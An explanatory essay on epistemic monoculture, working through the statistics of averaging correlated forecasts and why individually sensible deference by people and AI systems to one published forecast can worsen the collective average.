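# Epistemic monoculture: what happens when people and AI systems defer to one aggregated forecast

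## What it means to defer to one aggregated forecast

An aggregated forecast is one probability or estimate that combines the judgements of several forecasters, human or AI. Examples include the average of a panel's guesses and the price of a contract on a betting market. Such forecasts have a good record, and people who know the record often adopt the number unchanged. If enough of them do so, the result may be an epistemic monoculture, in which most people and AI systems depend on the same source or on sources that share the same errors.

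Suppose a forecasting website publishes a 60% probability that two countries at war will agree a ceasefire by the end of March. An energy ministry uses the forecast to decide how much gas to store, and a newspaper prints it in a story about the talks. An AI agent that buys grain for a food importer reads it on the website, or perhaps in the newspaper, and plans its orders accordingly. All three rely on the same judgement, so if the website's forecasters have overlooked something, all three have overlooked it too. An outsider who doesn't know this might well take their agreement as a sign that the forecast is sound.

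Everyone in the story acted reasonably, since the 60% forecast is probably better than what the ministry's own analyst could produce in an afternoon. But the website is accurate partly because its contributors know different things and make different mistakes, and widespread reliance on it may reduce those differences.

### What goes into an aggregator and what comes out

An aggregator is the rule, market or AI system that produces the aggregated forecast. The simplest is the average, which counts every forecast equally, including outliers. If five forecasters give 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 90%, the average is 38%. If the last forecaster moves from 90% to 100%, the average rises to 40%, but the median, the middle number of the five, stays at 30%.

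Metaculus, an online platform where anyone can forecast, publishes a "community prediction", which is a median of its users' forecasts with more weight on recent ones. Suppose the 40% and the 90% are the newest of the five and count double (the weights are invented). The weighted median is then 40%, so the published figure can reflect new information even if the other three forecasters never update. A median also limits the influence of small groups. Spiro (2026) points out in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* that a minority of users who copy an AI system's answer may not move the community prediction detectably. But if the copiers hold more than half of the weight, the median is the answer they copied.

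In a prediction market, traders buy and sell a contract that pays, say, one dollar if an event happens, and people read a price of 60 cents as a probability of 60%. The price depends on the money traded, so someone with a lot of cash and a firm opinion can move it a long way. People who already agree with the price have no reason to trade, so their views don't affect it.

In an ensemble of AI models, several models forecast the same question, and a rule or another model merges their answers. The company Cassi AI runs one of the strongest ensembles. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, Cassi's system breaks a question into sub-questions and search queries, retrieves current material and filters it for relevance. Several models then forecast, and another language model analyses their reasoning and gives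 the final probability, which need not be close to the average of their forecasts.

A single language model's forecast is also an aggregate, though less obviously, since nobody submitted a forecast to the model. The model learned from the writing of a very large number of people, and when a user asks for a probability, its answer combines what they wrote, with weights that nobody chose and nobody can look up. Spiro gave each model only a question's title and background and required it to return one number between 0 and 1. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, treat such prompting as the least agentic end of a range. They also describe more agentic systems that search for evidence and call tools, and hybrids that pair a language model with a statistical one.

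Aggregated forecasts also draw on one another. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark for comparing AI systems with human forecasters, takes some of its questions from Metaculus and from markets such as Polymarket. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) stresses that forecasters start from the current price on those questions. An AI system that receives a price of 60% and returns 61% has hardly given a second opinion. A careful grain buyer who compares the market, Metaculus and an AI forecaster could see much the same number three times.

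### Deference, independent judgement and overall belief

In the ministry example, the analyst's own evidence, such as diplomatic cables and the history of earlier talks, points to a 30% chance of a ceasefire. That is her independent judgement, meaning what she would conclude from her own evidence before seeing the aggregated forecast. Then she sees the website's forecast of 60%. She cannot tell what it is based on, but she knows the website has a better record than she does, so she reports 55%. This is her overall belief, which also gives weight to what others believe.

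Her move of 25 points is deference. To defer is to move one's stated belief toward a source because of its record, without checking its reasons. In the simplest model the overall belief is a weighted average,

overall belief = (1 − w) × independent judgement + w × aggregated forecast,

and going from 30% to 55% when the aggregate stands at 60% means that w is 25/30, or five sixths. The newspaper, which printed the 60% unchanged, had a w of 1. If the analyst had instead read the forecasters' comments, learned of a secret meeting between the two sides and raised her estimate because of the meeting, that would be ordinary learning, even if she had landed on exactly 55%.

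A colleague who hears only "55%" can't tell that the analyst's own estimate was 30%, because someone whose own estimate was 50% could give the same figure after moving halfway to the aggregate. To recover the analyst's independent judgement, the colleague would need to know the aggregate she had seen and the weight she gave it, and people rarely report either. The cables still exist, but the figure she passes on leaves out most of what they implied about the ceasefire.

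The analyst herself has a strong case for deferring. Dominus counted 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August 2026. Of those with enough resolved market questions to judge, 442 scored worse than the market price they had started from, and none beat it after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. There is a similar gap in Spiro's data on 568 resolved Metaculus questions, where the community prediction had a Brier score of 0.084 and three language models, all well behind today's, scored between 0.161 and 0.183. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better.

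### Three conditions and three harms

Deferring is often the better choice, so it does damage only when further conditions hold. Spiro sets out three for AI systems: they make systematic errors, the errors are correlated across models, and people adopt them. The same conditions apply to any shared source, including a market. The second then requires that the other sources people could turn to share its errors.

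Calibration is the test for systematic error. A forecaster is well calibrated if, across many forecasts of 60%, the event happens about 60% of the time, so a single 60% forecast followed by no ceasefire is not a systematic error. Large aggregators are mostly well calibrated. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* summarises an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms, published in October 2026. The analysis found that overall the probabilities matched how often events happened, but that in some highly consequential areas the platforms consistently estimated too high or too low.

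*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), an analysis of prices on the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket, gives an idea of the size of such errors by reporting calibration slopes. A slope of 1 means that prices match how often events happen, and a slope above 1, on the usual log-odds scale, means that prices stay too close to 50%. On Kalshi, the slopes for sports were between 1.00 and 1.01, while those for politics ran from 1.19 on the smallest trades to 1.74 on the largest. At those political slopes, an event priced at 70% happens between 73% and 81% of the time, if nothing else distorts the price. A ministry that took its political probabilities from Kalshi would therefore repeatedly use estimates too close to 50%, and would have little chance of noticing the error from any single event.

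People who defer to an overly cautious aggregated forecast could still notice the problem by checking other sources, unless those are too cautious as well. Errors shared by AI models spread to human forecasts only if people adopt the models' answers. Spiro found that three models from rival companies had strikingly correlated errors, but he could detect no effect of AI answers on Metaculus forecasters' predictions.

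People who discuss monoculture tend to conflate three harms. One is that today's aggregate becomes less accurate. Suppose the website invites the ministry's analyst to contribute, and she enters her 55% instead of her 30%. Her entry mostly repeats the website's earlier number, so the information in her cables barely affects the aggregate. This harm occurs only if the people who defer also contribute, and it shows up as a worse Brier score.

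Another harm is that less new information gets collected in the future. If the 60% is free and good, the ministry may stop paying anyone to read cables. The aggregate can stay as accurate as it was last year, and the loss appears only when the situation changes and nobody has been watching. The chain of conditions does not cover this harm, because an aggregator without any systematic error could cause it, and a better forecast gives people less reason to check. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, adds a loss that has little to do with accuracy. People who only collect the number miss the structured thinking that experts and decision makers do in a scenario-planning exercise. He cites work by the psychologists Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation.

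One harm of deferring to a shared forecast is that many people are wrong at once, and this can get worse even as everyone's accuracy improves. Suppose a hundred grain importers forecast the harvest independently, and each gets it badly wrong in one year out of five. In a typical year, about twenty of them buy too little, and the others can sell them some. If all hundred instead use a shared forecast that goes wrong in only one year out of ten, the average number of mistaken importers falls from twenty to ten a year, which a comparison of Brier scores would show as an improvement. But in the year the forecast is wrong, all hundred are short of grain and have nobody to buy from.

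### How AI forecasters now compare with people

These worries applied to polls and markets long before AI systems could forecast well, but AI forecasts have since become better and easier to get. The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines, shows how fast they have improved. Bots that Metaculus built on general-purpose models placed 37th of 551 entrants in summer 2025, 23rd of 539 that autumn and 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, an overview of several analyses. Specialised systems did better. Preseen, a forecasting start-up, came third in the spring 2026 Cup, according to de Neufville (2026) in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. He works with Preseen, but a year earlier he had argued that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. By 20 August AI agents held five of the top ten places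 in the summer Cup, and in September one of them became the first AI to win it, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported.

A separate Metaculus comparison puts ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 20.03 points per question. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a gap of 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer, when the difference was a statistical tie (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot. Adding more bots to the team did not help, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12.08 points.

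ForecastBench results support the same conclusion. The benchmark compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Harford explains that on its accuracy index, a forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 100, and one who answers 50% to everything scores 50. The typical superforecaster scores 68.9, the best specialised AI system 68.8 and an ordinary member of the public 62.8. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute judged that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters, but warned that it last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to adjust statistically for the difference in questions. Dominus's point about prices also applies here, because a system can do well on the market questions largely by repeating the market's forecast. Even a score of 68.9 is far from perfect. Someone who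 put 68.9% on everything that happened and 31.1% on everything that did not would earn the same score, so people who all deferred to the best of these sources would still share a lot of error.

Cost may matter as much as accuracy. Alexander (2026) recalls in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that getting a forecast of this quality used to mean hiring a team of superforecasters, which took thousands of dollars and several weeks, or hoping that a prediction market covered the question. He estimates that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems. A ministry, a newspaper and a grain buyer can each ask for a probability on almost anything, whenever they like, and may well ask the same model.

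Some institutions already publish such numbers. One is Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) sets Metaculus probabilities beside those of three AI forecasting companies, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, and includes the AI systems' reasoning. For six events, it also gives the median of the group's own expert survey. This is better than the invented case because readers can see where the sources disagree and check the reasoning before accepting a number. It is harder to tell how many separate opinions the page contains, because that depends on whether the companies' systems had already looked at the Metaculus figure and how far their underlying models make the same mistakes.

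## Why averaging forecasts works and what correlated errors cost

The more forecasters' errors overlap, the fewer separate opinions their average contains. Suppose three grain importers forecast a harvest of 45, 48 and 60 million tonnes, and the actual harvest is 50. Their mean forecast of 51 is closer than any single forecast because the two low guesses partly offset the high one.

### The error identity

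The importers' squared errors are 25, 4 and 100, or 43 on average, while the squared error of the mean is only 1. The missing 42 is the group's prediction diversity, the average squared distance of the forecasts from their own mean. (They lie 6, 3 and 9 away from 51, and the squares 36, 9 and 81 average 42.) The sum comes out exactly for any forecasts and any outcome:

squared error of the mean = average squared error of the individuals − prediction diversity.

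The proof splits each forecaster's error into their deviation from the mean forecast and the mean forecast's own error. Squaring the sum of these two terms produces a cross term, which averages to zero because the deviations sum to zero. Krogh and Vedelsby derived the identity for groups of neural networks in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, and the social scientist Scott Page popularized it as the "diversity prediction theorem". It also applies to probabilities, as Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, and the squared errors are then Brier scores.

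Since diversity can't be negative, the mean never does worse than the average individual, but it can easily do worse than the best one. If the harvest had come in at 48, the importer who said 48 would have beaten the mean.

The identity doesn't show that a more diverse group forecasts better, though people sometimes read it that way. If the third importer had guessed 90 instead of 60, diversity would have risen from 42 to 422, but average individual error would have risen from 43 to 543, and the squared error of the mean from 1 to 121. If all three had adopted 51, diversity would have been zero and the mean would have been exactly as good as it was with the original guesses. The identity holds in all these cases, so we can't use it to tell whether a particular change to the group would help.

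Krogh and Vedelsby explain that more disagreement improves the average as long as individual errors don't grow. Their own experiment shows how hard that is to arrange. They trained five networks to approximate a simple curve from 200 examples. To make the networks disagree more, they withheld 40 examples from each, using different ones for each network as far as possible. But each network then had less to learn from, and the average was no better than when all five saw every example. With other set-ups, withholding examples could make the average better or worse.

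### How many forecasters a crowd is worth

Predicting how well an average will do, before anyone knows the outcome, takes an assumption about the errors. Suppose n forecasters are unbiased, so that their errors average zero over many questions. Each has the same error variance s², and the errors of any two have correlation r. The variance of their summed errors then contains n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing by n² gives the error variance of the mean:

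s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

As more forecasters join, the term with n in it shrinks towards zero, but rs² stays the same. If r is zero, averaging a hundred forecasts cuts the variance to a hundredth of a single forecast's. If r is 0.2, it cuts the variance to about a fifth, and even a million forecasts could not bring it below a fifth.

The same fact is easier to grasp as a head count. A group of m independent forecasters has an error variance of s²/m, and setting this equal to the formula above gives the effective number of forecasters:

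m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Averaging forecasts from 100 people whose errors correlate at 0.2 is about as accurate as averaging forecasts from 4.8 people whose errors are independent. Adding more people at that correlation can't raise the equivalent number above 5, because the limit is 1/r, where r is the correlation.

| Error correlation r | 5 forecasters | 20 forecasters | 100 forecasters | Limit |
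|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | none |
| 0.05 | 4.17 | 10.26 | 16.81 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 2.78 | 4.17 | 4.81 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.90 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 1.23 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985) worked out this equivalence in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and called the upper bounds "remarkably low". The result seems to have surprised people in the field. In *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) tried to explain intuitively why one more correlated expert usually adds so little.

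Once the crowd is moderately large, changes in r matter far more than changes in n. At a correlation of 0.2, going from 100 people to 1,000 raises the effective number only from 4.81 to 4.98, while lowering the correlation to 0.1 among the original hundred raises it to 9.2. If r rises from 0.2 to 0.3, as it might when people defer to a common source, the effective number falls to 3.3. Dismissing ninety of the hundred forecasters while r stayed at 0.2 would reduce it less, to 3.6.

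Real forecasters differ in accuracy and in how strongly their errors correlate. In *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) proved that the formula still holds for the average group of a given size if s² is the average variance and r is the average covariance divided by that variance. They applied it to the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs with about 40 participants. The error correlations were 0.80 to 0.84 for economic growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation, depending on the forecast horizon. At the shortest horizon, forty growth forecasters are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and forty inflation forecasters to about 1.7.

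Averaging five growth forecasts cut the mean squared error by 16% compared with a single forecast, and averaging fifteen cut it by 18.5%. For inflation the reductions were 34% and 39%. Diebold and colleagues think inflation forecasters disagree more because inflation is more complicated, so a wider range of models is worth considering, while simple models of growth are hard to beat. They also use a formula to show that an eleventh forecaster adds 1.8% as much improvement as the second did, however correlated the forecasters' errors are. They don't conclude that the survey is too big, because the formula describes the average group of five, and an unlucky five can do much worse.

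### Bias, shared noise and private noise

The variance formula assumes unbiased forecasters, but real ones may share a bias. Suppose everyone who forecasts the harvest relies on an official figure for planted land that includes abandoned fields, and so overestimates by 2 million tonnes every year. They also all use the same weather forecast, which is too optimistic in some years and too pessimistic in others. This adds shared noise with a variance of, say, 4. Each forecaster also makes their own mistakes, which add private noise with a variance of 16. The random part of each forecaster's error then has a variance of 20, of which 4 is common to everyone, so r is 0.2.

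A single forecaster has a mean squared error of 4 + 4 + 16 = 24, where the first 4 is the square of the bias. The average of a hundred forecasters has an error of 4 + 4 + 0.16 = 8.16. Averaging reduces the private noise term from 16 to 0.16 and leaves the other two terms unchanged.

Bias and shared noise need different remedies. Anyone with a long enough record of past forecasts can notice a steady overestimate of 2 and subtract it, which brings the 8.16 down to 4.16. Shared noise changes sign from year to year, so no fixed correction removes it. Reducing it requires a forecaster who uses a different weather forecast, and even that won't help with events nobody could have foreseen. A pandemic throws off every growth forecast in the same direction, so the high correlations in the Philadelphia survey don't prove that economists copy one another.

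Some correlation comes from what forecasters read. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) models a panel of AI agents in which a share p of each agent's error comes from evidence that all of them see and the rest from evidence that only one agent sees. If the two kinds of evidence are equally noisy, the correlation between any two agents' errors is p²/(p² + (1 − p)²). This is 0.1 when p is 0.25, 0.5 when p is 0.5, and 1 when p is 1, at which point averaging no longer reduces the error.

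Giving people different evidence helps less if the pieces of evidence are correlated. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) presents a model in which the correlation between the pieces is the central factor. If one analyst looks only at rainfall and another only at soil moisture, and neither adds any noise, their forecasts are exactly as correlated as rainfall and soil moisture. The paper also describes a study at *Time* magazine in which thirteen managers and sales staff received the same five facts and forecast how many pages the magazine would sell in a year. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. The formula for the effective number needs the correlation between the forecasters' errors, so 0.60 can't go straight into it. That figure measures the correlation between the forecasts themselves, and good forecasters will agree a lot simply by being right.

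### When a weaker forecaster deserves weight

In 1969 John Bates and Clive Granger worked out how to weight two unbiased forecasts so that the combination has the smallest possible error variance. If the forecasters' errors have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation r, the weight on forecaster 2 is

w₂ = (s₁² − r s₁s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2r s₁s₂),

and forecaster 1 gets the rest. Suppose a grain importer already employs an analyst whose error has a standard deviation of 3 million tonnes, a variance of 9, and can afford one more. One candidate is just as accurate but learned the trade in the same office, so that r is 0.9. Hiring her lowers the variance from 9 to 8.55. The other candidate is worse, with a standard deviation of 4, but his errors correlate with the first analyst's at only 0.2. With the optimal weight of 0.33 on his forecasts, the variance falls to 6.84, so he is the better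 hire.

The weaker analyst should get a positive weight as long as r is below s₁/s₂, which is 0.75 here. At 0.75 the importer should ignore him, and above that his optimal weight is negative, reaching −0.53 at r = 0.9. At such a high correlation he tends to make the stronger analyst's mistakes on a larger scale, so when his forecast is above hers, hers is probably too high as well.

With more than two forecasters, the calculation uses the variances and covariances of everyone's errors, which have to be estimated from past forecasts. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, review fifty years of work on the problem and report that simple averages often beat the theoretically superior weights, which is known as the "forecast combination puzzle". One possible reason is that small errors in the estimated correlations can change the weights a lot. In the importer's case,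 moving r from 0.75 to 0.9 takes the weight from zero to −0.53, and ten years of harvests would hardly be enough to tell those two correlations apart. Equal weights avoid the estimation, and they are optimal when all forecasters are equally accurate and their errors are equally correlated.

Low correlation also matters more in larger groups. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* derives that the most accurate type of forecaster should be in the majority in small groups, while the type whose members' errors are least correlated should dominate large ones. For example, one type might have an error variance of 9 and a correlation of 0.6 among its members, and a second type a variance of 16 and a correlation of 0.2. A single forecaster of the first type is much more accurate than one of the second. But by the variance formula, groups of four are nearly level (6.3 against 6.4), groups of five favour the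 second type, and in very large groups the variances approach 5.4 and 3.2.

Aitchison and colleagues, who work at the forecasting company Mantic, found something similar among AI models. Using 113 questions, they scored every possible team of five forecasts drawn from five models, with at most three forecasts from any one model. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but leaving it out lowered the best team's score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where answering 50% to everything earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because similar models could take its place. The exact figures are only indicative, because the best team was chosen and scored on the same 113 questions and the researchers gave no confidence intervals.

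### Why agreement between sources can be weak evidence

The hundred harvest forecasts, with their shared bias and shared noise, are scattered around their mean with a standard deviation of about 4 million tonnes. Someone who assumes they are independent and unbiased will divide that by the square root of 100 and expect the mean to be off by about 0.4 million tonnes. Its typical error is actually 2.9 million tonnes, about seven times as large. The scatter reflects only the private noise, because any error the forecasts share moves their mean by the same amount. The scatter would be the same if the shared bias were 20 million tonnes instead of 2 million.

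Disagreement among forecasts is better evidence about their accuracy than agreement is. By the error identity, the average squared error of the individual forecasts is at least as large as their diversity, so widely scattered forecasts must be badly wrong on average. The converse fails, as Krogh and Vedelsby note, so closely clustered forecasts may all be accurate or all be wrong.

Dependence between forecasts changes even the probability a reader should believe. Suppose a ceasefire looked like an even bet until five analysts each received some evidence, and each now says 70%. If they all read the same diplomatic cable, 70% is the right conclusion. If each has independent evidence, each piece favours a ceasefire by 7 to 3, and multiplying the odds gives a probability of about 98.6%. The average is 70% in both cases. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* shows that averages and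 medians have this weakness in general, because when forecasters accurately use different information, no rule that always stays strictly between the lowest and highest forecast can in practice make full use of what they know. A reader who learns only that five sources say 70% therefore can't tell whether to believe 70%, nearly 99% or something in between. A sixth source that says the same won't help much unless she finds out what evidence the sources used.

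## How sensible individual deference can make the average worse

When people with independent errors all move their estimates towards the same published forecast, their errors become correlated. Each person may become much more accurate while the average of their estimates gets worse.

### The best weight for one person and for the average

Suppose n grain importers estimate the harvest from their own contacts. Their errors are unbiased and independent, each with variance s². A website publishes a forecast whose error has variance t² and is independent of theirs. Like the ministry's analyst, every importer reports a weighted average of her own estimate and the published forecast, with weight w on the forecast. The error variance of one report is then

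(1 − w)²s² + w²t².

Increasing w reduces the importer's own error but brings in more of the website's. The derivative with respect to w is zero when (1 − w)s² = wt², so the best weight for an individual is

w = s²/(s² + t²).

Now suppose a ministry averages all n reports. The importers' own errors partly cancel, but the website's error is the same in every report and doesn't cancel at all. The error variance of the average is

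(1 − w)²s²/n + w²t²,

which has its minimum at

w = (s²/n)/(s²/n + t²).

Replacing s² with s²/n is the only change, but it makes the best weight much smaller when there are many importers. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, derive the same weight for an authority that wants the average action in an economy to be close to the truth.

If each of a hundred importers is typically off by 10 million tonnes (s² = 100) and a website is typically off by 2 million (t² = 4), an importer minimizes her error variance by giving the website a weight of 100/104, or 0.96. This lowers her variance from 100 to 3.85. But if all hundred importers do this, the error variance of their average rises from 1 to about 3.7. The best weight for the average is 0.2, which would lower its variance to 0.8.

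| Weight w on the published forecast | One importer, t² = 4 | Average of 100, t² = 4 | One importer, t² = 0.25 | Average of 100, t² = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 64.2 | 0.80 | 64.0 | 0.65 |
| 0.4 | 36.6 | 1.00 | 36.0 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 6.6 | 2.60 | 4.2 | 0.20 |
| best for the individual | 3.85 | 3.70 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When each importer uses the weight w that is best for it individually, the correlation between any two importers' errors equals w. By the formula for the effective number of forecasters, a hundred reports with a correlation of 0.96 are equivalent to 1.04 independent ones. The ministry has replaced a hundred poor but independent estimates with nearly the equivalent of a single good one.

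The importers have no reason to choose 0.2, since it would raise each one's error variance from 3.85 to 64. An importer who deferred less would improve the average only very slightly, and the benefit would go to the ministry. Pollution is similar, because each person's contribution to the damage is too small to affect their own decision. Asking people to be more careful or more rational wouldn't help, because 0.96 is already the right choice for each importer.

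### How good the published forecast has to be

Suppose the website buys satellite images and its error variance falls to 0.25. Importers should now give it a weight of 0.9975, which is almost complete deference. The average of their reports then has an error variance of about 0.25, compared with 1 if nobody deferred and 0.20 at the best weight of 0.8. Deference still wastes some of the importers' information, but the loss is small compared with the gain from using the website.

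Somewhere between 4 and 0.25 the effect on the average changes sign. Substituting the individual's best weight into the variance of the average shows that deference makes the average worse than no deference when

t² > s²/(n − 2).

For the hundred importers, the threshold is 100/98, or about 1.02. The published forecast therefore has to be about as accurate as the average of 98 independent importers' forecasts, which is a demanding standard if that many importers really are independent.

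Real forecasters' errors are usually correlated even before anyone publishes a forecast. If the website's error is still independent of theirs, the same condition holds with the effective number of forecasters in place of n. At an error correlation of 0.2, a hundred importers are equivalent to 4.8 independent ones, and the threshold for the website's variance rises to about 36. Deference to the website with a variance of 4 now lowers the variance of the average from 20.8 to 3.7. If the effective number is 2 or less, deference to an independent source can't make the average worse, however inaccurate the source is, because sensible individuals would give a very bad source very little weight. The growth forecasters in the Philadelphia survey had an effective number of about 1.2, so this applies to them.

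A published forecast is rarely independent of the errors that forecasters share, so deference will usually help less than that result suggests. If the website also relies on the official figure for planted land, its forecast will contain the same error about abandoned fields as the importers' forecasts, and deferring to it won't correct that error. The example with a hundred independent importers is therefore close to a worst case for deference, and the version with correlated importers and an independent website is close to a best case.

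### What an observer can recover

Averaging the reports discards information that the ministry may still be able to extract. If it knows the published forecast and the weight each importer gave it, it can calculate

own estimate = (report − w × published forecast)/(1 − w).

Say the website forecasts 52 million tonnes and an importer's own estimate is 60. If she gives the website a weight of 0.96 (more exactly, 100/104), she reports 52.3. The ministry can recover her estimate of 60 by subtracting the website's share and dividing by the remaining 0.04. If it does this for all hundred importers, it can average their original estimates, give the website a weight of 0.2 and get the optimal variance of 0.8. The importers still keep their accurate combined forecasts.

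The calculation is unreliable when the weight on the forecast is high, because dividing by roughly 0.04 multiplies any mistake by about 26. If the importer rounds her report to 52, the ministry will conclude that she agreed with the website exactly. If it wrongly thinks her weight was 0.98, it will calculate her own estimate as 67. If her weight was 1, the ministry can't recover her estimate at all. Asking people for their own estimate before they see the forecast is much easier, and is one of several practical corrections for shared information.

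Another exception arises when the website's forecast is the mean of estimates from all hundred importers. If they all then move towards this forecast by the same fraction, the mean of their reports doesn't change. If they defer completely, the average is as accurate as before, and each importer's error variance falls from 100 to 1. If the website had surveyed only fifty importers, its forecast would have an error variance of 2, and complete deference would double the variance of the average by discarding the other fifty importers' information.

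Suppose importers defer to a website's forecast that already reflects everyone's evidence. Any harm from this comes later, when new evidence arrives. If the importers' contacts report a drought next month, the forecast will miss it unless someone passes the news on. If the website updates its forecast from the importers' public reports, it may mostly get its own earlier number back. AI systems retrained on their users' reports have the same problem.

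### When people also want to match one another

Morris and Shin's paper is best known for a stronger claim, that better public information can make individuals less accurate too. This can't happen in the importers' case, because someone who only wants to be right can always ignore a bad forecast. People in Morris and Shin's model want to be close to the truth but also to coordinate with everyone else, as a trader may care both about what an asset is worth and about what others will pay for it.

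A public signal is then useful for two reasons, since it is evidence about the truth and it also influences everyone else. If c is the importance of matching others, on a scale from 0 to 1, each person gives the public signal a weight of

s²/(s² + (1 − c)t²).

When c is zero, this weight is the same as the importers'. If the public signal is as noisy as a person's private information and c is 0.75, people give the public signal a weight of 0.8, although 0.5 would be best for accuracy. Each person leans towards the public signal partly because the others do.

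Morris and Shin judge the outcome by how far people are from the truth on average. They leave out gains from matching others because, in their model, each such gain is someone else's loss. Suppose c is 0.75 and the public signal's error variance is eight times that of private information. People should give the signal a weight of one ninth but give it one third, and their average squared error ends up a third higher than it would be without the public signal. Morris and Shin mention that Australia switched from monthly to quarterly trade balance figures because noise in the monthly figures was making financial markets too volatile.

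Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted the mathematics but disputed the conclusion readers had drawn from it. Making a public signal more precise reduces accuracy only if c is above one half and the signal's error variance is more than eight times that of private information. The variance threshold is lowest, at eight times, when c is 0.75, and it rises to 10⅔ times when c is 0.625 or 0.875. Svensson thought a signal that noisy was very unlikely to come from a central bank, which spends far more on collecting and analysing data than any private firm does.

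He also compared having a public signal with having none. In this model, a signal at least as accurate as one person's private information always makes individuals more accurate, even though they rely on it too much. In the example with equal noise and c at 0.75, the signal reduces their average squared error by 32%. Most aggregated forecasts are easily as accurate as one person's private information, so Morris and Shin's result is a poor argument that such forecasts make individuals worse off. This doesn't affect the importers' problem, which doesn't depend on people wanting to match others and arises even when the published forecast is 25 times as precise as an individual's.

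In a reply under the same title, Morris, Shin and Tong accepted Svensson's conclusions and turned to signals that share errors. In their example, a central bank has two equally noisy pieces of evidence, one of which contains an error that also affects people's private information. Combining both pieces halves the variance of the bank's announcement. Yet people's average squared error is 0.39 if the bank publishes this better estimate and 0.35 if it publishes only the independent evidence. If the shared error is half as large in the bank's evidence, which Svensson considered more realistic, publishing the better estimate helps instead.

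Morris and colleagues also worried about the bank's ability to learn from markets. A central bank watches markets for information about the economy, but the better it is at shaping what traders believe, the more it will see "merely its own reflection". A forecasting website that uses market prices has the same problem if traders read the website.

James and Lawler (2007) later changed the model to let the central bank act on its information directly as well as announce it, and found that announcing it was always undesirable. *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) studied a broader class of economies and confirmed that a motive to coordinate makes people's actions more sensitive to public information. When people benefit from acting differently from one another, their actions are less sensitive to it. In an extension of Morris and Shin's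 model, such people rely too much on private information. An importer might do this if she expects her rivals to rush into the market when the website predicts a bad harvest. None of these models requires people to act one after another, whereas information cascades arise when people copy earlier choices.

### Experiments in which people see each other's estimates

The results of two well-known experiments appear to conflict on whether people should see one another's estimates. For *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues recruited 144 students in Zurich and divided them into twelve groups of twelve. Each group answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the police had registered in 2006. The students gave five estimates per question and earned money for each one within 40% of the truth, with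 more for closer estimates. Between estimates, they saw the group's average on two of the questions, everyone's individual estimates on another two, and nothing on the remaining two.

A few students guessed far too high, which made the ordinary average useless. The true number of murders was 198, but the average first guess was 838. The researchers therefore measured errors on a logarithmic scale, which amounts to using the geometric mean, here 174. On this scale, seeing others' estimates greatly reduced the diversity of the group's guesses without significantly changing the error of their mean. If anything, the error fell slightly. The paper attributes the fall to a quirk of the experiment. Students saw the inflated ordinary average and raised their guesses, most of which had been too low.

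The word "undermine" in the title refers partly to the estimates converging without their average getting better, though it didn't get worse either, and partly to how convergence affects anyone relying on the group. Lorenz and colleagues sorted the twelve estimates and counted how many lay on each side of the truth, taking the smaller number as their indicator. It is 6 if the truth is in the middle of the estimates and 0 if it is outside their range. Compared with the control condition, seeing others' estimates lowered the indicator by about one and made the students more confident. A government that consulted such a group would get a narrower range of answers from more confident people, with an average no better than it was at the start.

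By the error identity, if diversity falls and the error of the mean doesn't change, individuals must have become more accurate on average. Farrell's reanalysis of the Zurich data confirmed this, according to Becker's 2018 dissertation, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*. So looking at the other estimates was a good idea for the students themselves.

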